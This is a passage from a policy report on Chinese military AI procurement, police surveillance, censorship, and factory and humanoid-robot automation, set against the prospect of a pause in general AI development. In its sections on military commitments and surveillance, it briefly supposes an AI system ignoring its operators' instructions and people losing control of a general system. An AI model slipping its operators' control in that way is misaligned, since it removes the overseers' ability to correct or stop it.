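By the end of 2024, PLA units were asking suppliers to deploy large language models, including DeepSeek's. The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), lists three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for people making military decisions, and tailoring false content to particular audiences. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the main AI passages from the report, which came out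 in December 2025. Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, and that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an "opportunity" to build private companies' breakthroughs into its systems. The quoted passages include no claim that the PLA has fielded any particular model.

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Other planned uses included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, closed networks where units practise hacking. The PLA had also explored running these models, along with Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, on isolated networks to write software and power agents. Some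 uses were mundane, such as generating medical records.

The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The visits could reflect a close partnership, a sales meeting or a security inspection. The two Republican chairmen want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, so they have a reason to interpret the visits as unfavorably as possible. The procurement records are stronger evidence than the visits because PLA units wrote them for their own purposes.

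DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models, which PLA units can install on closed networks without the companies' cooperation. PLA use of DeepSeek's models is therefore poor evidence of what the company wants, and DeepSeek's stated aim of building AGI is a separate matter. Chinese military researchers have also used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems, according to the Reuters report *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026).

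The armed forces also want the chips that frontier developers need. Between 2019 and 2025, units and institutions linked to the PLA repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips, according to the US-China Commission's report as summarised by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The stated uses included cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. More recently, Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, bought H200 chips and rented computing power despite American sanctions. The commission concludes that Chinese chips still fall short of what the PLA needs. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, also uses the procurement documents to argue for tighter controls.

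During a pause on training more capable models, the PLA could keep using the models it has already downloaded. Its sonar classifiers and drone software would keep improving, since they need far less compute than a frontier model. The PLA would lose most in cyber operations, software writing and the analysis of large volumes of text, where a better general model makes a better tool. PLA commanders might accept that loss if they expected the American armed forces to respect the same limit. They would be less likely to accept a unilateral halt, because the Pentagon is also buying general models. In December 2025 it launched a platform that offers commercial models to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

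### Doubts within the PLA

Chinese military writers have been less confident about AI than the purchasing notices suggest. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* is based on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. The writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding the technology. The 2021 procurement study found that some officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Meanwhile, military-affiliated laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control that could go into such weapons.

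Weak data is a persistent problem for China's military AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have few recordings of real combat to train systems on. According to the US-China Commission's 2026 report, as summarised by SANA, Chinese researchers think a shortage of realistic, varied data is hindering efforts to improve perception in unmanned systems. Lessons from Russian drones in Ukraine could help fill this gap, but they would be less useful for a naval war around Taiwan.

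Even a small error rate in recognition can make most of a targeting system's alarms false. Suppose an area contains 10,000 ships, ten of them enemy warships, and a system classifies 97% of ships correctly. It would find nine or ten of the warships but also flag about 300 civilian ships as warships, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right. More sensors can reduce the errors, which helps explain why so many PLA units ask for data fusion, but the extra sensors also require good training data.

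The PLA's distrust of its officers makes the problem worse. Officers with poor judgement would gain the most from a machine's advice but are the least able to notice when it is wrong. Probasco and colleagues warn that overreliance on decision support could lead to miscalculation and escalation. If the PLA used AI to interpret foreign events, the AI might also distort an American signal meant to calm a crisis before it reached Chinese commanders.

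The PLA has kept buying AI despite these doubts, and the short deadlines in the requests suggest that it is dealing with them by testing many cheap systems. The articles predate DeepSeek's rise, so some of their pessimism about Chinese technology has probably faded, though the complaint about data was still current in 2026. Writers who describe a gap with the United States may also be arguing for more money. The PLA's concerns could support limits on particular uses, such as automatic firing, but officers who think today's models are too unreliable for war have a reason to want better ones.

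### What China has accepted on military AI

China made its clearest commitment on military AI in November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting. It gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance, and it did not cover conventional weapons, early-warning systems or the software that advises a leader before the decision.

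China's record is more mixed at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on the narrower wording. He may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to deal with Washington directly. Neither China nor the United States signed the final declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

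At the United Nations, China has supported restraint on terms that would place few limits on it. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop after launch and that could evolve by themselves. A drone swarm with an off switch would fall outside that definition. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

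In November 2026 the American side said that both Xi and President Trump wanted humans involved in military decisions. This statement is broader than the nuclear one but vaguer, since "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. It is also an American account of what Xi wants.

All of these commitments govern how armed forces use AI, while a pause would restrict how developers build it. China could keep a human in charge of every nuclear launch while its companies trained models of any size. It could also agree to cap training runs and still deploy swarms that choose their own targets, because those run on much smaller models. A rule about weapons also would not prevent people from losing control of a general system in a civilian data centre.

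Xi also gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the 2024 statement, because he already had strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. The Party insists on its command of the armed forces and would not want to delegate the gravest order to a machine. A limit on general AI would affect companies, ministries and the PLA's cyber units, so the statement is weak evidence that he would accept one.

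A pause in general AI development could be easier to verify than a rule about weapons. The chips and electricity for a large training run are hard to hide, while a software update can remove the human from a drone's firing decision without any visible sign. But inspectors would have to enter Chinese computing centres, some of which belong to universities and companies that also work for the PLA. This military-civil fusion gives Beijing a security reason to keep inspectors out, even if it wanted a pause.

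## Surveillance in procurement notices, leaked software and field studies

Chinese police forces were buying AI on a large scale years before ChatGPT. Outsiders know quite a lot about these systems because researchers have reverse-engineered a police app, collected tens of thousands of purchasing notices and estimated how facial recognition affects protests. Most of the surveillance they describe relies on cameras, databases and narrow models. Police, prosecutors and censors have more recently added language models, the part of this surveillance that a pause in general AI development could affect.

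### From the camera to the officer

The system starts by collecting data. Cameras record faces and number plates, while phones, identity cards and vehicles leave traces of where their owners have been. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "City Brain" operations centre in Shanghai's Pudong district. The centre had links to at least 290,000 cameras, according to press reports from 2021, and also tracks emergency calls, waste disposal and visitor numbers in parks.

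Software then identifies the person in the picture by converting the face into a list of numbers and looking for the closest match among the photographs on file. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2018 a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. If such software wrongly matched one stranger in a million, each search would produce about 30 false matches, so somebody has to check the results.

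A match gives the police a name, which they can use to look up other records. *China's expanding surveillance state* (The New York Times, 2022) examined bidding documents and concluded that the government wanted to learn as much as possible about each person's identity, activities and social connections.

The system raises an alert when the data meet certain conditions. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, issued a tender for software that would spot illegally parked cars and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time". The town didn't specify in the tender what kind of crowd should trigger an alarm. Baidu won the contract. The town's platform can pass alarms up to the City Brain.

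Finally, officers act on what the system finds. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The ministry presumably picked a case that went well. Ryan and colleagues write that combining data across departments and cities is at least as hard as collecting it, and Chinese officials think they have a lot left to do.

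### The police app from Xinjiang

The best evidence of how alerts reach officers comes from a non-public police app. Police in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale, use the app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the main surveillance systems there. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the organisation's findings.

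Officers use the app to enter personal details, from the colour of someone's car to their height in centimetres, and to report suspicious behaviour. The platform also flags people for them to investigate, including anyone who uses a phone registered to another person, consumes more electricity than "normal", or leaves their registered area without police permission. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. It can send an officer to investigate someone because a relative has a new phone number. Supervisors use it to assign tasks and score officers' performance.

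Some of the people the platform flagged ended up in "political education" camps, which held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but police had orders to follow it without question.

The researchers could read the instructions built into a November 2017 version of the app, but they had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they couldn't see how many people the system flagged or how often officers complied. Someone who knew the app recognised their screenshots. Human Rights Watch says Xinjiang's systems are unusually intrusive but share their basic design with those that police were planning across China.

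Many of the triggers need little AI. A computer can compare an electricity bill with a threshold, or a person's location with their registered address, without machine learning. The platform's power came from the amount of data and the number of officers available to visit people's homes. Its supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, one of the PLA's main AI suppliers.

### What 76,000 purchasing notices show

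ChinaFile, a digital magazine published by Asia Society, studied surveillance across China using 76,375 notices posted on the government's purchasing website between June 2004 and May 2020. It included a notice only if it contained a surveillance keyword and came from a body whose main work involved monitoring or controlling the population. About 7,000 notices came with supplementary documents, some of them hundreds of pages long.

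The number of surveillance procurement notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. This figure doesn't measure how many cameras agencies bought or how much they spent, and some of the increase may come from agencies publishing more of their purchases. National policy also called for more surveillance. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes Project Sharp Eyes, which nine Party and state bodies, including the NDRC, launched in 2015 to extend video surveillance to public spaces everywhere, including the countryside, by the end of 2020.

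The researchers found that coordination between these systems was "partial at best" and that nobody could be sure how well they worked. The procurement notices, like the PLA's tenders, aren't enough to establish how well the systems work.

### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

To measure the effects, Beraja and colleagues combined data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other public security bodies awarded 28,023 of these contracts to facial-recognition companies.

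The researchers compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself over time, and removed changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. Simply comparing cities with each other would be misleading, because richer cities might have both more protests and more money for technology. A city that bought facial recognition because it expected trouble might also still have more protests than its neighbours, which would make the technology look useless.

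They also used the weather as a natural experiment. Suppose people are protesting in several cities on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one city but misses another. The storm creates a difference in unrest that is unrelated to either police force's plans. If the dry city then buys more facial recognition, the unrest probably caused the purchase. The actual analysis starts with 18 weather variables and uses a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predict unrest, taking into account whether people are protesting elsewhere that day.

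In the simple analysis, an increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) raised police purchases of facial recognition by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The weather-based estimates were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

The researchers then tested whether protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where the police already had more facial recognition. In their baseline estimate, when the weather was one standard deviation better for protest, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average stock of AI. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, unrest rose by 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was about half, rather than a quarter, when police had bought cameras along with the AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect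 better-run or more modern local government.

The weather method fails if weather affects police purchases in some way other than through unrest. For example, a storm could damage cameras or change a city's budget. This probably isn't a large problem for the first finding, because the results barely change when the researchers account for local income and government revenue, and weather alone doesn't predict purchases.

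The second finding, that the technology works, is less secure. Although the weather varies by chance, the stock of police AI doesn't, and police forces that buy more of it may also recruit more informants or detain more organisers in advance. The researchers checked police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, but they couldn't observe every tactic. The baseline estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, though two of the four versions pass the usual 5% test.

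The unrest data come from news reports, so if police with better surveillance were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would seem to prevent protests that had merely gone unreported. The effect is similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship is a less likely explanation. The study gives good evidence that unrest leads to purchases, and moderate evidence that purchases reduce unrest.

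### What police contracts do for AI companies

Beraja and colleagues also followed companies before and after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49%, and about five of those were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts. Police data and money may have helped them build products for other buyers.

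However, companies that win police contracts in tense places could be better connected than others. To test this, the researchers compared them with companies that won other government contracts in the same kind of place. The police contractors produced 9.8 more products, but the gap fell to 4.0 and lost statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for company and contract size. When they used the weather to predict unrest, a gap of about four products was statistically significant. They also note that a large contract is one way police spending helps a company, so adjusting for contract size may remove part of the benefit being measured.

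The study counts new products, which is a poor measure of their importance. Because it covers only facial-recognition companies, it can't show whether police spending drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. It is therefore weak evidence on whether surveillance has sped up or slowed Chinese work on AGI.

Some companies, including Baidu and iFlytek, both sell to the police and build general models. An iFlytek subsidiary also supplies the PLA. Ryan and colleagues report that by October 2024, 89 Chinese judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlytek's Spark language model.

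### What language models add

Language models help most with sorting through the material a camera network produces, which is far more than officers can read or watch. In 2023, prosecutors in Shanghai began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and they added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to depart from its recommendation, for instance by asking for probation instead of prison, must explain why and fill in an approval form. In Anhui province, a similar system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%.

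Police uses are less well documented. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek's R1 model, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Models trained on both images and text can search footage for a description, such as a man in a red jacket with a suitcase, without engineers building a separate detector for red jackets. But R1 processes only text, so other software would have to turn the video into written records before R1 could analyse it.

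These announcements came during a national craze for DeepSeek, when local officials had strong reason to show they were keeping up. Ryan and colleagues say generative AI is still at a fairly early stage in city surveillance. Their report received funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, but most of these examples come from Chinese tenders, state media and official posts.

Censorship is further along. Local governments were buying software to monitor public opinion long before language models were good enough to help. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analyses some 3,100 procurement notices for such software from 2007 to 2020. AI now does much of the first screening. Tencent and Baidu sell systems that check text, images, audio and video, block clear violations and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Smaller companies buy these tools because the law makes them responsible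 for what their users post.

People still make the difficult decisions. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements posted in 2025 and found that employers wanted reviewers with "political acumen" who could recognise satire and coded language. Most entry-level jobs paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also report the software's mistakes, which helps engineers improve it. Commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because few customers would pay for models in those languages. The state is therefore funding models in minority languages to monitor what speakers of those languages say and write.

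Some officials appear to have used American chatbots too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts, some apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that the company banned for using ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. Morton's *OpenAI blocks accounts tied to China's surveillance and phishing efforts* reports that some users wanted help designing large systems to monitor social media.

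In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) says the tactics in OpenAI's report included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to social media platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says its investigators found real online activity consistent with some of what the user described.

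OpenAI sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish, so these reports don't show how common such use is. They are still useful because the users weren't writing for the public. Many of their requests were for office work such as drafting plans, editing reports and looking people up. Chinese models can also do this work, so losing access to ChatGPT probably didn't stop them.

### Limits on facial recognition, and who must obey them

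China restricts what businesses may do with people's facial data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats this data as sensitive and requires anyone collecting it to have a specific purpose and a real need. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the police ministry added detailed rules in June 2025. A business can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Nobody may install facial recognition inside hotel rooms, public bathrooms or changing rooms. An organisation that stores the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

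These limits barely constrain the police. The 2021 law applies to state bodies, but they don't need people's consent when carrying out their legal duties, and they needn't inform people if doing so would interfere with those duties. The law allows identification equipment in public places where it is necessary for public security, as long as signs warn people. The police can claim that almost any camera is necessary, and a citizen who disagrees has little chance in courts that the Party controls. Even before this law, Human Rights Watch thought that many, perhaps all, of the practices it found in Xinjiang broke Chinese law.

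Similarly, if Beijing imposed a pause through rules for companies, those rules might leave state laboratories and the security services exempt. Foreign governments would need to check the rules for such exemptions.

### What surveillance implies for a pause

Most Chinese surveillance, like most military AI, could continue through a pause, because it runs on small, specialised models or on general ones that the police already have. The hardest problem for the police is combining data from different departments, which has more to do with bureaucracy than with model size. Models for Uyghur or Tibetan would probably fit under a cap as well, because the lack of a market held them back.

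A pause in general AI development would hurt the state most in censorship. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the remaining need for human reviewers, and a pause would delay that. But this is a modest reason to oppose a pause, because the current arrangement works well enough for the Party and reviewers are cheap.

Inspection could be a bigger obstacle, as it could be for data centres that also serve the PLA. Baidu's commercial cloud hosts parts of Pudong's City Brain, so foreign inspectors checking Baidu's data centres for large training runs might come close to police data. Beijing would want an inspection method that showed how much computing was going on but not what it was for.

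The Party's wider concern with staying in power could lead it either to pause AGI development or to speed it up. Leaders who fear losing control of society have reason to fear a system that could help citizens organise, or that ignored its operators' instructions. They also have reason to hurry, because a foreign government with much stronger AI could use it to break into Chinese networks or influence Chinese opinion. A verified mutual halt would ease both fears, but if China stopped alone, its fear of foreign AI would grow.

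So far the leadership has mostly treated AI as a means of control. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. In *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, the European Values Center takes the session as a sign that leaders have overcome their earlier hesitations and fully embraced AI. That may be an overstatement, since using AI to police the internet doesn't commit them to building AGI.

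Beijing can also address many of its political fears without stopping development. It can decide who may use a powerful model, filter its answers and punish companies that let forbidden material through, much as it already does with chatbots. A pause on training would make sense mainly if leaders feared losing control of the model, and the surveillance records contain almost no evidence on whether they have this fear.

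## Factory automation in robot counts and industrial targets

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. A pause in general AI development would not affect most of this automation, but it could hold back the AI agents and humanoid robots that the government also wants in factories.

### Why China automates

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects China's robot market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Its *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) gives a labour shortage as the main reason. The IFR represents robot makers, who gain from such forecasts, but China's population is ageing and shrinking, and its factories depend on a large supply of workers.

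Having fewer workers also raises wages, so a robot pays for itself sooner. Chinese factory wages have risen for decades, and some low-wage work has moved to countries such as Vietnam. Exporters can automate to keep their prices down. Officials also describe AI as a source of "international competitive advantage" in their AI + Manufacturing opinions, the AI+ initiative's plan for factories.

Chinese officials want self-reliance, so they favor domestic robots and software for factories. Chinese brands supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57% in 2024, because sales by foreign suppliers grew faster. Factory managers evidently still buy foreign machines when these suit them better.

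### What the robot statistics count

The IFR uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A machine built for a single task is not multipurpose, so it doesn't count, however advanced it is. The definition also doesn't require AI, so an arm that repeats the same path counts as one robot, as does an arm that uses a neural network to pick mixed parts out of a bin.

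China's robot installations grew by 20% in 2025 and made up 59% of the world total. Electronics companies bought 96,400 robots, car makers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, which together was about 72% of China's total. Installations fell by 37% in the food and drink industry and by 92% in textiles, according to Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

China had 2,027,000 robots at work at the end of 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Installations in 2025 would have raised the total to nearly 2.4 million if no robots had been taken out of service. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the world total at 5 million.

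China looks less automated once its huge workforce is taken into account. The IFR used to report that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post by the blogger ameliakmichael, calculates that with about 1.76 million robots in China, this figure implied only 37 million workers. That was close to an official count that left out private companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the robots by the 105 million employees gives a density of 167 per 10,000.

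The federation has since revised its method. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China 166 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, ranking it 22nd in the world. The United States has 307 and South Korea, the leader, has 1,220. The 166 figure is close to 167 partly by coincidence, because the two describe different years. The revised density implies about 122 million workers, so the federation now seems to count the self-employed.

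### What the AI + Manufacturing opinions ask for

Eight central bodies, including the industry ministry (MIIT), the NDRC and the CAC, drew up the AI + Manufacturing opinions in December 2025. MIIT published them two weeks later. In CSET's translation, the targets for 2027 include:

- three to five general-purpose large models in "deep application" in manufacturing
- specialised large models that cover every industrial sector
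- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that other companies can copy
- two or three globally influential companies that dominate their "ecosystems".

No target measures output per worker, costs or defects. The officials also didn't define "deep" or "high-level", so MIIT could reach 1,000 agents by counting demonstrations that no factory relies on.

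The first appendix covers five groups of industries: raw materials, equipment, consumer goods, electronics, and software. Officials want steelmakers to use models to trace defects and adjust production, and cement makers to use them to control kilns. They also want software that proposes car body shapes and simulates their drag. Other entries cover ships, spacecraft assembly, drug discovery, chip design, porcelain glazes, and tea roasting.

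Much of this automation needs only narrow models, such as a program that predicts the strength of cement from kiln temperatures and past batches. Chinese officials ask for "small AI models tailored to niche industrial settings" and lightweight models on the factory floor, where a slow response could spoil a part.

But they also give agents an unusually large role, as CSET notes in its introduction to the translation. A generative model might write a report that a bearing is likely to fail. An agent could also order the part, book an engineer and move work to another machine. The officials want agents built into machine tools and robots to give them more "autonomous decision-making". They also want research on how groups of agents can coordinate, and app stores where factories can find agents.

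The second appendix is more cautious. It advises companies to start with management and design before moving on to production, and to try better prompts and give the model access to company documents before retraining it. It also recommends testing a model under real factory conditions before relying on it and, for production, tracking how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

On safety, the opinions encourage companies to test industrial models regularly for false output, accuracy and robustness. Companies should also filter a model's inputs and outputs so that malicious commands don't reach machines. Officials are to set up risk monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response, and to explore ways to register agents, verify their identity and control their access. These measures could limit the damage from a faulty agent in a factory. The opinions don't limit how capable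 a model may become or set conditions for halting its development.

### Robot lines, unstaffed factories and model-run plants

Three kinds of factory automate different work, though news coverage often treats them as stages of the same technology. On a conventional robot line in a hypothetical pump-housing plant, engineers program each arm to repeat a path, while workers load parts, clear jams and change tools.

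The plant would also need machines to feed in parts, inspect them and recover from jams to run the same line with nobody on the floor. These machines can all run on fixed programs, which is easiest when the product rarely changes. People still maintain the equipment between runs or watch it from a control room.

A general model could take over the planning. If a customer raised an order from 500 housings to 800, the model would read the message, check the stock of metal, rewrite the schedule and choose a program for each machine, perhaps with a manager approving the result. The opinions similarly call for "autonomous responses to order modifications" and production lines that rearrange themselves in real time.

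A factory with no workers could run without a general model, so video of robots working in the dark is poor evidence of advanced AI. A plant that does use such a model could still have hundreds of people on the floor. The robot statistics don't distinguish the three either, because a plant with 50 arms adds 50 to the total in each case.

### Humanoid shipments and prices

Humanoid robots are more closely connected to general AI than ordinary industrial robots are, because their makers promise machines that can do many jobs in places built for people. They are still much rarer, and estimates of their number differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a fourth, from an industry group led by Zhang Feng.

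| Who counted | Whose shipments | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | All makers worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | All makers worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng's group | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |

The group's six-month figure for China is higher than Counterpoint's nine-month figure for the whole world, just over 38,000. The group didn't disclose how it counted. Even a single company can have several totals. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold.

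Humanoid robot prices vary widely. A small humanoid from Noetix is priced at 9,998 yuan (about $1,500), according to Daily Maverick. UBTech, which makes larger machines for factories, earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size units in 2025, an average of 760,000 yuan each, including services. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 on revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average price was therefore at most about 206,000 yuan, and lower if some of the revenue came from other products.

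Most humanoid robots probably don't work in factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts over 60% of shipments in entertainment, performance, research and data production. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may partly be using different labels, since a robot that greets theme park visitors could count as commercial. In December 2026, Counterpoint said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

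### Eight robots in a working factory

According to AgiBot, eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts accurately to within one millimetre at one factory (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). The company also claimed a 100% success rate in telling good products from bad ones.

A success rate means little without the number of products checked. If the robots had sorted 300 products without a mistake, their true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A plant that made 10,000 products a day might then misclassify up to 100 of them. The robots' positioning accuracy isn't remarkable. Ordinary industrial arms often work to a tenth of a millimetre or better, so a humanoid has to justify its cost by switching between tasks more easily.

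Eight robots would cost about 1.65 million yuan at the ceiling of 206,000 yuan each. Assuming a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, and ignoring maintenance and supervision, the robots would pay for themselves in about two years if they replaced eight workers, or about four years if they worked at half a person's speed and replaced only four. AgiBot's accuracy and success figures don't show which case is more realistic. The deployment shows that the robots can do useful tasks in a real factory, but not that they raise productivity.

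A Reuters investigation, carried by Khaleej Times as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), found much weaker performance at a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people guide more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks to collect data. An experienced trainer might need 50 attempts to get one usable movement, and a novice 300. Three staff members said the centre had no clear path to profit. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, described much of what the industry shows as "dancing disguised as working".

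### State money and official warnings

Public money accounts for a large part of the demand. *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi "thổi phồng" doanh thu* (VietTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese news site The Paper reviewed 30 tenders for humanoid robots and found that state-owned companies paid 74% of their total value. Another Chinese site, Huxiu, described local governments and robot makers jointly funding data centres that then bought the makers' robots. Under a typical 9:1 split, a maker would put in 10 million yuan and the local government 90 million, and the centre would spend some of the total on the maker's robots.

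The industry ministry expects even faster growth. In July 2026, one of its officials said China would build more than 100,000 humanoid robots that year. To reach that number by Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship about 62,000 in the fourth quarter, almost four times as many as in the third.

The NDRC has warned about this expansion since November 2025, when it counted more than 150 humanoid companies and said that too many similar models could crowd out research. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines telling local governments to avoid blind investment and bubbles in new technology, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026). The guidelines also call for wider use of AI, including in humanoids. These warnings were about waste, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would slow AI development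 for safety reasons.

### How far large models have reached production

MIIT's claim that over 30% of large industrial enterprises use AI doesn't show how many use large models. A camera that spots scratches would presumably count, and so would a chatbot in the sales office. The AI + Manufacturing opinions tell officials to set up metrics for monitoring how companies apply AI, which suggests that officials lacked good ones at the end of 2025.

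A useful survey would ask a random sample of factories, including small ones, whether a large model affects production itself. To measure the benefit, researchers would then need to compare adopters' output and defects with those of similar factories that hadn't adopted one. Robot installations, shipments and company case studies can't replace this. Companies choose which pilots to publicise, and a factory that buys a model in a boom might have raised its output anyway.

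### Why factories would want stronger general models

Factory agents need to be very reliable, so their users have a reason to want better models. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Engineers can reduce failures with checks and human approval, but a stronger general model may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

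Robot control creates similar demand. In August 2026, the NDRC said it would support vision-language-action models and world models, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Developers often build one on a general model that already connects pictures with words. A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as where a box will land if the robot drops it.

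A pause on larger general models would slow some factory automation, but probably not much at first. The NDRC named a shortage of training data as the current constraint on robots, and companies could keep collecting data during a pause. They could also adapt existing open-weight models. The 2027 target of three to five general models in manufacturing doesn't require more capable models.

The conflict would grow if leaders came to rely on general-purpose robots to make up for the shrinking workforce. A robot that could take over almost any factory job after a short briefing would need much of what people mean by AGI, at least in the physical world. But China could also install many more conventional robot arms, since its factories have only a little over half as many robots per worker as American ones.

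## Which Chinese companies aim at general AI, and with what resources

Private companies build most of the general models that Chinese factories, police forces and PLA units adapt. Several of these companies say they want to build AGI, and the head of one has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. But they have far less compute than their American rivals, and analysts disagree about whether China is racing to AGI.

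### What the companies say about AGI

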